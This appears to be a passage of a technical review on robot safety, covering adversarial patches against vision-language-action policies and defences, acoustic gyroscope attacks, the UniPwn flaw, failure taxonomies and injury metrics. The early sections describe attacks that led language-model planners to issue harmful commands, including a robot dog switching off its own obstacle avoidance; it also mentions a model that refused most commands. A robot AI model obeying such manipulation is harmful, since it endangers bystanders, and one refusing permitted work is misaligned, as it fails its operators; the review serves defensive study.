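Joint sensors can help detect patches that disrupt how a model locates the robot's arm in an image. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's calibration to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. They compare this with the position given by the model's visual features. A large difference triggers an alarm, and the program then masks the suspicious parts of the image.

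This is also one of the few experiments to use real hardware. A WidowX AI arm picked up a toy duck and put it in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials. It succeeded in 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch in view, and in 16 of 20 with the defence switched on.

The principle could apply to any robot that can see part of itself, but each new body would need its own geometric model and camera calibration. A drone that can't see itself could not use the defence in this form. Wang, Li and Xu also acknowledge the defence may miss attacks that change how the model sees objects but not how it sees the robot. *RefCloth* may partly work this way, as it sometimes made π0.5 put the wrong item in the basket.

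Some defences can be copied from one policy to another. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision encoder to resist patches on one set of tasks, then added the resulting weight changes to policies for other tasks, without training those policies against attacks. Task success under attack rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on one set of tasks and from 10.0% to 68.6% on another. It fell to 72.6% and 34.6% when the researchers designed new patches against the defended policies.

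The technique requires policies with the same vision encoder architecture and the same starting weights. Robots that inherit a flaw from a shared backbone might also be able to share the repair, though it may protect against only some attacks. In a test on OpenVLA, training against one attack gave 60.4% success under that attack but only 2.8% under another. On a physical PiPER arm, a version that combined two sets of weight changes raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, still less than half.

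All four studies cover only robot arms. They show that an input can carry over between models, and probably between arms, but they include no measurements for cars, drones or humanoids.

### Sensors and vendor software

An attack on a robot's hardware may depend on the exact part that the manufacturer bought. In 2015, Yunmok Son and colleagues tested whether loud sound could disturb the gyroscopes that drones use to measure rotation. Seven of the 15 types they tested resonated and gave wrong readings. The researchers then attacked two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, but the other didn't.

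Two drones of similar shape can respond differently to the same sound, and a drone with a vulnerable part won't necessarily crash. Conversely, a humanoid and a drone might use the same model of gyroscope and both get false readings from the same sound. The humanoid would still need its own test, because its balance controller may use the readings differently. The attack may not matter at all for an arm bolted to a bench, because the arm doesn't need a gyroscope to stay upright.

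Robots with different body shapes can share a weakness when they run the same vendor software. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth setup system of several Unitree robots. They reported it in the four-legged Go2 and B2 and in the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within wireless range could take control of the robot's computer.

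UniPwn is the clearest example here of a vulnerability shared by robots with different kinds of body. The Go2 and G1 move very differently, but they come from the same company and had the same flaw. A robot dog similar to the Go2 but made by another company might not have had it, so comparing robots by appearance can mislead a safety team. For this kind of vulnerability, a list of software components would be more useful than a description of the body.

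The layers therefore give different answers:

| Layer | What carried over | Where it was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The method, with new requests for each robot | A driving model, a wheeled robot and a robot dog |
| Vision model | Sometimes the identical picture | Robot arms, mostly in simulation |
| Action output | The picture, mainly within one model family | Simulated robot arms |
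| Sensor hardware | The method, on some types of gyroscope | Gyroscopes and drones |
| Vendor software | The same flaw | Four-legged robots and humanoids from one company |

Both claims in the survey have some support. Attacks can carry over when robots share the attacked component, but sharing it is not always enough, as the UniVLA results and the second drone show. Researchers have tried too few attacks on robots with very different bodies to say whether attacks usually carry over.

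### From a corrupted output to harm

Many of these results fall well short of showing that a robot would injure someone. Dolphins wrote a plan to hit pedestrians, but no car moved. The attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 went further because the planners issued commands that the robots could carry out. The danger still depended on the situation, since a robot dog that walks forward and sits down is harmless unless it is carrying, for example, a bomb.

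Of the attacks Robey and colleagues tried, the one that came closest to causing harm got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would collide with whatever was in its path. The Jackal's planner could not do this because it could not bypass the robot's command interface or control the software underneath. Two robots whose language models are equally easy to trick can therefore pose very different risks if only one robot lets its model disable the safety systems.

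Tests on robot arms usually measure task failure. LIBERO counts it as a failure whether a robot freezes in front of a bowl or knocks it onto someone's foot. When *RefCloth* made a robot put milk in the basket instead of ketchup, nobody would have been hurt, but the same mistake with two bottles of medicine could be serious. The failure rates for VLA-Hijack and *RefCloth* therefore don't measure how often the attacks would cause harm.

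As with accidental faults, the consequences of a corrupted output depend on the robot's body, so an attack that corrupts the model's output equally well on two robots could be a nuisance on one and deadly on the other. An attack with a low success rate may therefore deserve more attention if the robot is heavy and works among people.

### When a whole fleet shares one model

The most worrying version of the shared-backbone argument is that many robots could fail at once. Suppose a company has 100 robots, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one robot fails per day, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more robots fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If every failure comes from a trigger that affects all the robots at once, the whole fleet fails on one day in a hundred.

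Most real fleets would fall somewhere in between. For N robots that each fail with probability p, the variance in the number of failures is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two robots. With 100 robots, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance almost 11 times as large as it would be if the failures were independent. A company that tests one robot at a time can estimate p quite well and still have no idea what ρ is.

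The attack studies provide part of the evidence on whether models fail together. The three OpenVLA versions not used to design VLA-Hijack each failed in at least 99.6% of episodes under that attack. If copies of these models all encountered the patch under similar conditions, nearly all of them would fail together, because each model almost never succeeds against it. At lower failure rates, averages are much less informative, because two models that each fail half the time might fail in the same episodes or in entirely different ones.

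None of these studies ran a fleet, so they did not measure how often many robots would encounter the same trigger at once. Robots working in different buildings may rarely encounter the same accidental trigger, such as an odd pattern on a tablecloth, but an attacker could make this common by putting up many copies of a patch. Makris and Finisterre warned that a robot infected through UniPwn could infect other Unitree robots nearby, which would spread an attack without any patches.

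A developer could also cause the problem by accident, by sending a faulty model update to every robot overnight. A mix of bodies would give some protection, since the same bad output would be less dangerous on some robots than on others. But a hospital that depends on all its robots working could still be left without deliveries, even if they all stop safely. Researchers have measured some of the weaknesses that different robots share, but the claim that a mixed fleet could fail all at once is still only an argument.

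## Failure taxonomies that cover several kinds of robot

To find out whether the robots in a mixed fleet fail for the same reasons, engineers record all their failures using a shared failure taxonomy, which is a fixed set of categories with rules for assigning failures to them. The rules matter as much as the categories. Suppose a drone and a robot arm each hit something because of the same badly calibrated camera. If one engineer files the drone's crash under "navigation" and another files the arm's collision under "contact", nobody counting the entries will notice that the camera caused both.

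### Cause, layer, event or consequence

In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues described a chain in which a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure. A taxonomy can use different parts of this chain to classify failures by cause (the fault), layer (the part of the robot where the error first appears), visible event (the failure as an onlooker would see it) or consequence (the damage that follows). For the robot that drives into a glass wall, the four labels might be "LiDAR can't detect glass", "perception", "collision" and "broken pane".

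Causes are the most useful labels for repairing a robot, but two investigators can easily choose different causes for the same failure. One might blame the LiDAR, while the other blames the decision to build the robot without a second sensor. The 2004 scheme allows both answers because it treats a component's failure as a fault in the larger system, which lets investigators trace the chain of causes back many steps.

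Failures classified by layer are easier to compare across kinds of robot, since most robots have sensors, a planner and a controller. However, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy merges perception with planning, so an engineer may not be able to tell which one failed. Visible events are usually easy to identify on video, but one event can have many causes. Consequences matter most for safety, but they depend partly on luck, since the same failure can drop a wrench on someone's foot or beside it.

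Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined several of these choices in *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), an early study of ground robots used for search and rescue and military work. They pooled ten studies of 15 robot models and recorded whether each failure had a physical or a human cause, how much it affected the mission, and whether the crew could repair it. The leading cause differed between studies, even though all the robots drove on the ground. In one study, motors, tracks and other moving parts caused half of the failures, while in another the control system caused 54%.

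### Coding one dropped load on three robots

Suppose a gripper with worn finger pads lets a 2 kg box slip. The table codes this event for an arm on a bench, a 6 kg drone and a 60 kg humanoid that holds the box 40 cm in front of its own centre of mass. The figures ignore air resistance.

| Field | Arm | Drone | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Worn finger pads | Worn finger pads | Worn finger pads |
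| Layer | Hardware | Hardware | Hardware |
| Visible event | Dropped load | Dropped load | Dropped load |
| Height of the fall | 0.3 m | 20 m | 1 m |
| Speed of the box at impact | 2.4 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 4.4 m/s |
| Energy of the box at impact | 6 J | 392 J | 20 J |
| Effect on the robot | Almost none | Accelerates upward at 3.3 m/s² until it reduces thrust | Centre of mass shifts back by 1.3 cm |
| Sensible first response | Stop | Reduce thrust and hover | Restore balance |

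A company could pool the first three rows from all its robots to learn, for example, how many lifts a set of finger pads lasts. It could not pool the other rows, because the same box hits the ground with about 65 times as much energy when the drone drops it as when the arm does, and stopping is a good response only for the arm.

A record also needs room for more than one event. In the pendulum model of the humanoid, an uncorrected balance error of 1.3 cm grows to 10 cm in about 0.6 s, so the robot may drop the box and then fall over. A form with space for only one event would include either the dropped load or the fall, but not the link between them.

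Real cases will rarely match this well. If a gust shakes the box loose from the drone, or the humanoid's camera misjudges the size of the box, the fault and the layer also differ, and only the visible event is the same.

### Letting a model find the categories

Experts take a long time to write a taxonomy by hand, and they may miss failures they did not expect. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) automated the process in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. Their program starts from recordings of failures and needs no categories in advance.

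It first shortens each video by working outwards from the moment of failure in both directions, keeping a frame only if an image model rates it as different enough from the last one kept. A vision-language model then uses the remaining frames to summarize what happened and suggest a cause.

Next, a language model sorts the explanations into groups and gives each group a name, a description and keywords. Since the result depends on how the prompt is worded, the program repeats this step with several wordings and has the model merge the answers into one taxonomy. Finally, the model assigns each failure to the categories that fit it and flags any that fit none.

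Gupta and colleagues checked these steps most thoroughly on RoboFail, a collection of kitchen failures by robot arms. Experts had already written explanations of the failures and a taxonomy of eight categories. A language model judged that the program's explanation agreed with the experts' in 76% of the 100 simulated failures but only 57% of the 30 real ones. When frames were taken at a fixed rate instead, agreement on the real videos was 42 to 43%.

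Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general-purpose model that wrote these explanations, also did better on the real videos than two models that other researchers had trained specifically on robot manipulation failures. Gemini scored 55% and the specialized models scored 47% and 13%, with a different judge used for this comparison. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use one tool on many kinds of robot.

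The discovered taxonomy covered all eight of the experts' categories, again according to a language model. The program also assigned individual failures to the discovered categories fairly well, with an F1 score of 86%. F1 combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of true cases that the program finds. A simpler method that matched each explanation to the most similar category scored 32%.

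The program can reach high agreement with experts without finding the cause of a failure, which Avižienis and colleagues call the fault. In one example, the program attributed the robot's failure to dropping a pot, and the expert agreed. Dropping the pot is the visible event, but the fault could have been a weak grip, a slippery handle or a badly planned movement, and an engineer would fix each of these differently.

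The researchers then ran the same method on two other kinds of failure.

| Domain | Recordings | Some of the categories it found |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot arms | 100 simulated and 30 real failures | Manipulation and control failures; perception and state awareness failures |
| Cars with human drivers | 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses | Rear-end collisions; unsafe lane changes; static obstacles |
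| Indoor ground robot | Collisions in a simulated office | Thin protruding objects; featureless surfaces; narrow gaps |

The same method produced a separate taxonomy for each domain, and the three taxonomies classify failures on different bases. The kitchen categories are mostly layers of the robot, the driving categories are mostly visible events, and the office categories are features of the surroundings that the robot misjudged. A car that hits the vehicle in front and an office robot that misjudges a gap might both have estimated a distance badly, but comparing the two lists would not reveal this shared cause.

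The driving and office taxonomies also had weaker checks. Gupta and colleagues report that the driving categories closely match a US Department of Transportation typology, and that several office categories, including glass doors, match ones that Bansal and another colleague had already found by hand. They did not quantify either match. Humans drove the cars, so the driving categories describe human errors, which the researchers used in place of logs from self-driving cars.

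The program flags failures that fit no category, so it could be used to test for a shared taxonomy. Someone could sort the kitchen failures using the office categories and count how many the program flags. The three case studies do not include that experiment.

The categories were useful within one domain. When the researchers used them to decide where to collect 40,000 more training samples for the office robot, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples was collected evenly across the environment. Giving a monitor the list of office failure types also raised its F1 score from 40.5% to 50.0% for the same robot in an unfamiliar building.

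### How well people agree on the categories

The survey by Domae and colleagues proposes categories for the specific problem of moving a model to a new robot. It sorts failures into four groups:

- **Semantics and perception:** the robot misunderstands the instruction or mistakes one object for another.
- **Robot data and interfaces:** the model's output doesn't match the commands that the new robot expects.
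- **Correspondence between bodies:** the model asks for something that the new body can't do, such as reaching a point beyond its arm.
- **Execution on the new robot:** the gripper slips, a movement is unsafe, or the robot can't resume after stopping.

A failure can have a main cause and a secondary one. If a model correctly predicts how an object should move but the gripper slips, the main cause is an execution error. The secondary cause might be a mismatch between the robots' bodies, because the model did not account for the new gripper's different contact with the object.

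These groups help people decide which other robots to check after a failure. If a robot misunderstood an instruction, every robot with the same model could make the same mistake, whereas a gripper that slipped may not point to a problem in other robots. But the survey proposes the groups as a way to report failures and doesn't apply them to failure records, so nobody has shown how consistently people would use them.

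The nearest evidence is the exercise in which three of the researchers sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by what each one shares between robots and where most of the work remains on a new robot. Domae and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of coders who chose the same category. P_e is the share of pairs who would agree if everyone picked categories at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

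Coders agreed more on what the methods share (kappa 0.78) than on the stage where work remains (kappa 0.33). The counts in the survey imply that pairs of coders agreed 84% of the time on the first question and 63% on the second. Part of the difference in kappa comes from chance agreement, which was about 28% for the first question and 45% for the second. Chance agreement was higher on the second because the coders put many of the methods into the same few stages.

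Ten of the 11 disagreements about remaining work were between neighbouring stages. Most were about whether the main difficulty was matching the model's output to the robot's controls or making stable contact afterwards. The researchers then added a rule for these cases that gives priority to the work that has to come first. The kappa of 0.33 predates that rule, so the revised categories may be easier to apply.

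The coders were sorting methods, but the same boundary would be hard to apply in a failure log. When a robot presses too hard on a glass, it may have received the wrong command or handled the contact badly, and a video looks the same in both cases. Coders who had worked on the survey together still found this distinction hard, so a team at another company would probably do no better.

None of the 21 ended up in the safety and recovery stage, which is only weak evidence of neglect. Domae and colleagues found more direct evidence of a gap in reporting when they checked what the publications on nine groups of systems report about moving to a new robot. For seven groups, they could not find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries, and a taxonomy can't help with failures that researchers don't publish.

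### One set of labels for eight kinds of body

The *Embodied First Exam* applied the same failure labels to a far wider range of robots. It tests coding agents, which are AI models that can write and run programs, on 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots of nine types. An agent can steer the robot step by step, write a program to control it, or train a policy.

The researchers ran eight agents on 456 of the harder tasks. In some tests, the agent could use only the robot's sensors and usually had only one attempt. In others, it had complete information about the simulation and unlimited resets. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent, succeeded in 34% of the sensor-only tests.

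Another AI agent labeled the failures. It divided each task into stages, such as opening a fridge or putting a tomato inside, then recorded the stage at which an attempt failed, up to two visible events and up to two root causes. In a grocery-carrying task, for example, Claude Opus 5.5's robot fell over with the milk, which the agent labeled "loss of balance" at the milk stage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's robot dropped the tomato, which it labeled "lost hold" at the tomato stage.

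GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the labels and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the rest. The researchers excluded 500 failed attempts, mainly because the agent never submitted an answer or a content filter cut it off. This left 4,772 failures:

| Body | Failures | Most common visible events |
|---|---|---|
| One arm | 972 | Inaccurate poses and collisions |
| Two arms | 791 | Inaccurate poses and collisions |
| Many-fingered hand | 514 | Failure to make contact |
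| Mobile robot with arms | 1,185 | Loss of balance (26%) |
| Humanoid | 1,073 | Loss of balance (32%) |
| Four-legged robot | 74 | Loss of balance (86%) |
| Simulated limbs with muscles | 160 | Failure to make contact (36%) |
| Drone with an arm | 3 | Lost hold (all three) |

For the arms, the table leaves out defects specific to one task, such as gaps in a painting. The balance percentages include attempts in which a robot walked badly but did not fall.

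In the exam, wheeled mobile robots often tipped over while driving, for example when the base hit a kerb or caught on a door frame. This is surprising because Sun and colleagues found that a wheeled base stays upright when its software pauses. A wheeled robot may be safe from falling while it stands still but not while it carries two arms through a doorway.

The percentages are shares of failures, so we can't tell from them which kind of robot falls most often. They also depend on the tasks the robots were given. All the four-legged robots' failures come from a single set of tests and occurred while the robot was trying to move or control its own body, so loss of balance would dominate there whatever the robot's shape. Similarly, about three quarters of the mobile robots' failures come from one set of household chores.

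The range of bodies is narrower than one might expect from 47 robots. Cars, the ninth type, have no entry in the breakdown. The three drone failures, all dropped loads, are too few to support any conclusion.

### Does the task or the body predict failure better?

The *Embodied First Exam* also tried to predict whether an attempt that reached a given stage would fail there. It measured the quality of these predictions by log loss:

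L = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of failure, and y is 1 if the attempt failed and 0 if it didn't. The formula heavily penalizes predictions that are confident and wrong. If a stage fails, the penalty is 0.22 for a prediction of 80% and 1.61 for a prediction of 20%.

The baseline prediction used only the test conditions, such as whether the agent had to rely on the robot's sensors. The researchers then added one piece of information at a time and checked the predictions on tasks not used to fit the model.

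| Information added | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| Which AI agent controlled the robot | 13% |
| Type of stage, such as "open" or "insert" | 7.4% |
| Which part of the robot makes contact, and how | 6.9% |
| Test suite | 3.9% |
| Kind of body | 2.8% |

The comparison can't show that the task matters more than twice as much as the body, because some stage types already contain information about the body. An arm on a bench, for example, never has to jump. The analysis also puts all humanoids into one group, although Pham and colleagues found that one model of humanoid fell far more often than three others. The prediction covers only whether a stage fails, so a missed grasp and a fall onto a bystander would count equally.

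All the reductions are fairly small. Knowing the stage type and the test conditions still leaves most of the uncertainty about whether a particular attempt will fail.

The researchers also tested whether the same kinds of stage are difficult in every test suite (a collection of related tasks). They set aside one suite and compared the failure rates of pairs of stage types in the others. For example, opening a door or lid might fail more often than closing one. They then checked whether the same type failed more often in the suite they had set aside, and repeated this for each suite.

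The order held for only 55% of 313 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the pairs were independent, a result that high would occur by chance about one time in 20. But the pairs overlap, since many include "open", so the evidence is weaker than that.

Broader categories did somewhat better. When the researchers grouped the stage types into nine categories, such as moving the robot's own body or operating a mechanism, the order held for 66% of 76 pairs. A taxonomy with fewer, broader categories may therefore transfer better between kinds of robot than a detailed one, but it gives an engineer less information about each failure.

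The suites differ in their objects, simulators and success criteria as well as their robots, so the 55% does not measure transfer between robot bodies. It is still a good reason to check a list of the "hardest" actions from one robot before using it for another.

Different agents tended to fail at the same stage of a task when they used the same robot. In tests with only the robot's sensors, two agents that both failed did so at the same stage 61% of the time on average, compared with 37% by chance. How they failed varied more. Even when two agents failed at the same stage, the labels for their failures shared a visible event only 40% of the time. In one task, seven of the eight agents caught a ball in a cup and then failed to catch it a second time, in three different ways.

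Logging the stage at which a robot fails can therefore show which part of a task needs attention, even when the visible events vary. But the comparison uses the same robot body throughout, so it doesn't show whether a different robot would also fail at that stage.

### Labels written by AI agents

The labels for causes are much less reliable than the other labels. In 47% of the failures, the label gives a cause no more specific than "Control". The AI agents that wrote the labels saw the video and the logs but not the exact state of the simulation, so they often couldn't tell a wrong estimate from a wrong movement. They named perception as a cause in only 4% of the failures in tests that relied on sensors, but the true share could be much higher.

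The two labelling models also left the cause blank at different rates. The researchers warn against using these labels to compare agents, and they base most of their own analysis on stages and visible events instead. They corrected earlier versions of the labels by hand and added the mistakes to the instructions as examples, but they don't report how often people agreed with the final labels. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled the failures of GPT-6 Astra, an agent from the same model family.

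The other studies also had the most trouble with causes. The program by Gupta and colleagues sometimes gave an event as a cause, and the coders in the AIST survey struggled to distinguish bad commands from bad contact. For now, a taxonomy for several kinds of robot should probably record the visible event as an observation and the cause as a hypothesis, with the evidence for it.

### The exam's safety suite

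Most of the 4,772 failures have little to do with safety. A robot that paints a character badly or misses a ball has failed its task without hurting anyone. *EAST* requires separate evidence about safety in its fault categories, but the exam's labels have no field for harm.

One part of the exam, the Embodied Safety Exam, does test safety directly. It has 72 tasks for single arms, pairs of arms and mobile robots with arms. The agent has to refuse requests that would cause harm if carried out literally, and complete similar requests that are harmless. Sometimes the danger is hidden or appears only after the robot has started. The grading program checks what physically happens in the simulation, so an agent can't pass by refusing in words and then doing the harmful thing.

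Pairing the requests prevents an agent from getting a perfect score by refusing everything, which is the problem with the model that refused most commands in the Unitree G1 study. It also means that a failure in this suite isn't necessarily dangerous, because an agent fails if it breaks a safety rule, refuses a harmless request, or is too clumsy to finish one. On a task with three spice jars, all eight agents failed while putting the second jar on a tray, but the stage label doesn't show whether a jar broke or ended up in the wrong place.

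Some of the failed attempts completed every stage of the task at some point, and most of these broke a rule. In a similar case from ManiGuard, a separate set of tasks with safety rules, GPT-6 Astra had to tip a potato into a box without touching the potato. The potato reached the box, but the attempt failed because a robot finger had touched the potato once. A test that checked only the potato's final position would have passed this attempt.

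GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but the main evaluation included 50 safety tests, and it failed 13 that at least one other agent passed. This was more than in any other suite. Each agent attempted each test only once, so some of these failures may be due to luck. Still, it seems that safety should be tested separately rather than inferred from a high overall success rate.

The taxonomy makes safety failures hard to count. It includes stages called "refuse", "warn" and "mitigate", but none of the 4,772 failures has any of these labels, because the researchers treated safety rules as conditions on other stages. The label for breaking a rule, "constraint violation", applies only when no more specific event fits. If a robot breaks a safety rule by dropping a knife, the failure may be labelled only "lost hold", just as it would be if the robot dropped a tomato.

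## Measuring danger on a scale that different robots can share

Engineers need numbers as well as labels to compare how dangerous failures are. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) starts from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's definition of risk as a set of triplets, each with a scenario, its probability and its consequence. A robot arm might have one triplet for pinching a finger and another for dropping a tool on someone's foot.

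Injuries are usually too rare to count while a robot is in development, so engineers also measure the margin, meaning the time or distance left before the harmful event. A robot that stops 2 cm from a person's hand causes no injury, but it comes much closer to causing one than a robot that stops a metre away.

Probability is the easiest part of risk to compare, because it has the same scale on every robot. The predictions have to be calibrated, so that events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. They also have to cover the same event over the same period. Zhong and colleagues predict collisions over the next 0.5, 1 and 2 s. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision per half-second would average 0.72 collisions per hour if it stayed constant, because an hour contains 7,200 half-seconds.

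### Time to collision and stopping margin

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

TTC = d / v

*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) lists time to collision among the common safety measures for cars. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) treats a moment as critical when a car is less than 3 s from a collision.

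Researchers use measures similar to time to collision for other robots. For drones, *RiskFly* (2026) calculates the time of closest approach, −p·v/|v|², where p and v are the obstacle's position and velocity relative to the drone. This equals the time to collision if the two are on a direct collision course. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) divides a robot's speed by its distance from an obstacle. The result is the reciprocal of the time to collision when the robot is heading straight for the obstacle.

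The 3 s threshold does not transfer as easily as the formula. A household robot moving at 0.5 m/s toward a chair 1 m away has a time to collision of 2 s, which would be critical for a car, but the robot can stop in under 30 cm if it reacts in 0.3 s and slows at 1 m/s².

The stopping margin takes braking into account. It is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the robot needs to stop, vτ + v²/(2a), where τ is the delay and a is the deceleration. The table compares two robots that are both 2 s from a stationary person and have a delay of 0.3 s.

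| | Pavement delivery robot | Delivery van on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Distance to the person | 3 m | 30 m |
| Time to collision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Deceleration | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 1.0 m | 32.6 m |
| Stopping margin | 2.0 m | −2.6 m |

The pavement robot can stop with room to spare, but the van will hit the person if all it does is brake.

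A margin in metres is still hard to compare, since 2 m is generous for a pavement robot and very little for a van. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the shortest time to collision at which braking still works:

T_brake = τ + v/(2a)

A robot can also steer around the obstacle. If it has to move sideways by a distance w and can accelerate sideways at b, it needs

T_turn = τ + √(2w/b)

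The normalised margin is the time available divided by the shorter of these times:

M = TTC / min(T_brake, T_turn)

If M is below 1, the robot can no longer avoid the collision by braking or steering, whatever kind of robot it is. With braking alone, M is about 3.0 for the pavement robot and 0.92 for the van. If the van is 2 m wide and the person 0.5 m wide, the van has to move 1.25 m sideways. Accelerating sideways at 4 m/s², it needs 1.09 s to do this, including the delay, which raises its M to 1.8. The van can avoid the person if the next lane is empty.

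In this simple model, T_brake grows with speed but T_turn doesn't, so steering becomes more useful as a robot goes faster. The model overestimates how well slow wheeled robots can steer away from an obstacle, because their turning radius limits their sideways acceleration. It also assumes that the obstacle stays still, but a person may run into a robot that has already stopped.

Two robots with the same value of M above 1 aren't necessarily equally safe, because the estimates of one robot's abilities may be more accurate than the other's. If the van assumes a dry road and a deceleration of 7 m/s², it will calculate a braking margin of 1.46 when the true figure is 0.92. A fair comparison would need a range for M on each robot, based on how much its braking, steering and delay vary in practice.

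### Severity scales for arms, drones and cars

The force and pressure limits for industrial arms that work beside people are based mostly on pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces them to a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 used the results to set limits for each part of the body, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept them unchanged.

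For sustained contact, the force limit is 65 N on the face, 140 N on the chest or hand, and 220 N on the thigh. The pressure limits include 110 N/cm² on the face and 120 N/cm² on the breastbone. For contact lasting under half a second, the specification doubles the limits for most of the body but not for the face.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, at which point both masses are moving at the same speed. Setting the energy in the spring equal to the kinetic energy lost by then gives

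v_max = (F/√k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass of each that takes part in the impact. ISO estimates an arm's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg payload has an effective mass of 10 kg.

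ISO/TS 15066 assigns the human hand a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. If the hand is free to move away, a 10 kg robot arm may hit it at 1.36 m/s under the force limit for brief contact. If the hand is trapped against a table, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite and using the limit for sustained contact, which reduces the permitted speed to 0.16 m/s. The arm's permitted kinetic energy falls from 9.2 J to 0.13 J, a factor of about 70. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but does not change the masses. Lowering only the force limit in the formula would still allow 0.68 m/s.

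ISO (2025) excludes airborne uses from ISO 10218-2, so these limits don't formally cover drones. European rules require a small drone in class C1 to weigh less than 900 g or to transfer less than 80 J to a person's head at terminal velocity. The US Federal Aviation Administration has categories for drones that fly over people. For all but the lightest drones, any injury must be no worse than a rigid object would cause by transferring 15 J or 34 J, depending on the category. The categories also ban exposed rotors that could cut skin, a danger that an energy limit wouldn't cover.

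Drone regulators also use ground-risk classes, which depend on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. In version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), published by a group of national aviation authorities called JARUS, a drone up to 1 m across that flies at up to 25 m/s is in class 4 over an area with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, and in class 6 over an area with up to 50,000. Because a ground-risk class combines severity with exposure, it can't serve as an injury scale for a robot arm.

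Car safety researchers mostly grade the injury itself. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for one that is currently untreatable. To predict head injuries from crash-test dummies, researchers use the Head Injury Criterion:

HIC = max (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Acceleration is measured in multiples of gravity, and the maximum is taken over all intervals up to a set length. For a dummy the size of an average man, US rules allow values up to 700 with intervals of up to 15 ms. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes an earlier study of robot impacts that found this criterion poorly suited to contact between people and robots and instead used contact force to predict fractures.

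AIS itself transfers more easily between robots, because a broken wrist is the same injury whether a car or a humanoid caused it. The same 2015 work describes tests that used AIS to measure severity when a 200 kg mobile robot, moving at 2 or 6 km/h, hit a child dummy fixed to a wall. But AIS can't rank contacts that cause pain without injury, which the arm limits are meant to control, so the two scales barely overlap.

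### Why equal energy does not mean equal injury

Kinetic energy, ½mv², seems a good common scale because engineers can calculate it for any moving robot. The next table lists it for a small drone near its legal top speed, a walking humanoid and a delivery van. The table also includes estimates from the two-mass model of how much energy would go into compressing the chest of a person who is free to move, if each robot had the same 162 J. The ISO specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg.

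| Robot | Typical speed | Energy at that speed | Speed at which it has 162 J | Energy that compresses the chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 0.9 kg | 19 m/s | 162 J | 19 m/s | 159 J |
| Humanoid, 60 kg | 1 m/s | 30 J | 2.3 m/s | 65 J |
| Van, 2,500 kg | 15 m/s | 281,000 J | 0.36 m/s | 2.6 J |

The share of the energy that compresses the chest is m_H/(m_R + m_H). For a light drone, this is nearly all of the energy, while the creeping van mostly pushes the person along. If the person has their back to a wall, all 162 J can go into the chest in each case, and the van's engine may keep pushing afterwards. Being pinned barely changes the energy that goes into the chest from the drone, but increases it more than 60 times for the van. The model treats the drone as rigid, so a real one that bends or breaks would transfer less energy.

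The danger also depends on which body part the robot contacts. In the ISO spring model, a face can absorb about 0.03 J in sustained contact before it reaches its force limit, compared with 0.48 J for a thigh.

In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested how much an object's shape affects injury. They swung aluminium shapes at pig feet, which stood in for human hands, in 1,080 glancing impacts. They saw no cuts or abrasions below 2.68 J with a wedge, 1.10 J with a thin sheet and 0.78 J with a sharp edge. The figure for the edge may be too high, because the gentlest test already had about 0.7 J. Injuries were more common at an impact angle of 70° (19% of impacts) than at 45° (11%). Kirschner and colleagues warn that the thresholds apply only to contact areas similar to those they tested, since injury depends on how concentrated the energy is.

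A draft ISO document on contact with moving machinery limits energy per unit of area, to 0.18 J/cm² for the mildest class of impact. Energy per unit of area is probably a better common scale than total energy, and the draft covers machinery in general, not only robot arms. A developer would still have to know which part of the robot might hit someone and how much of its surface would touch them.

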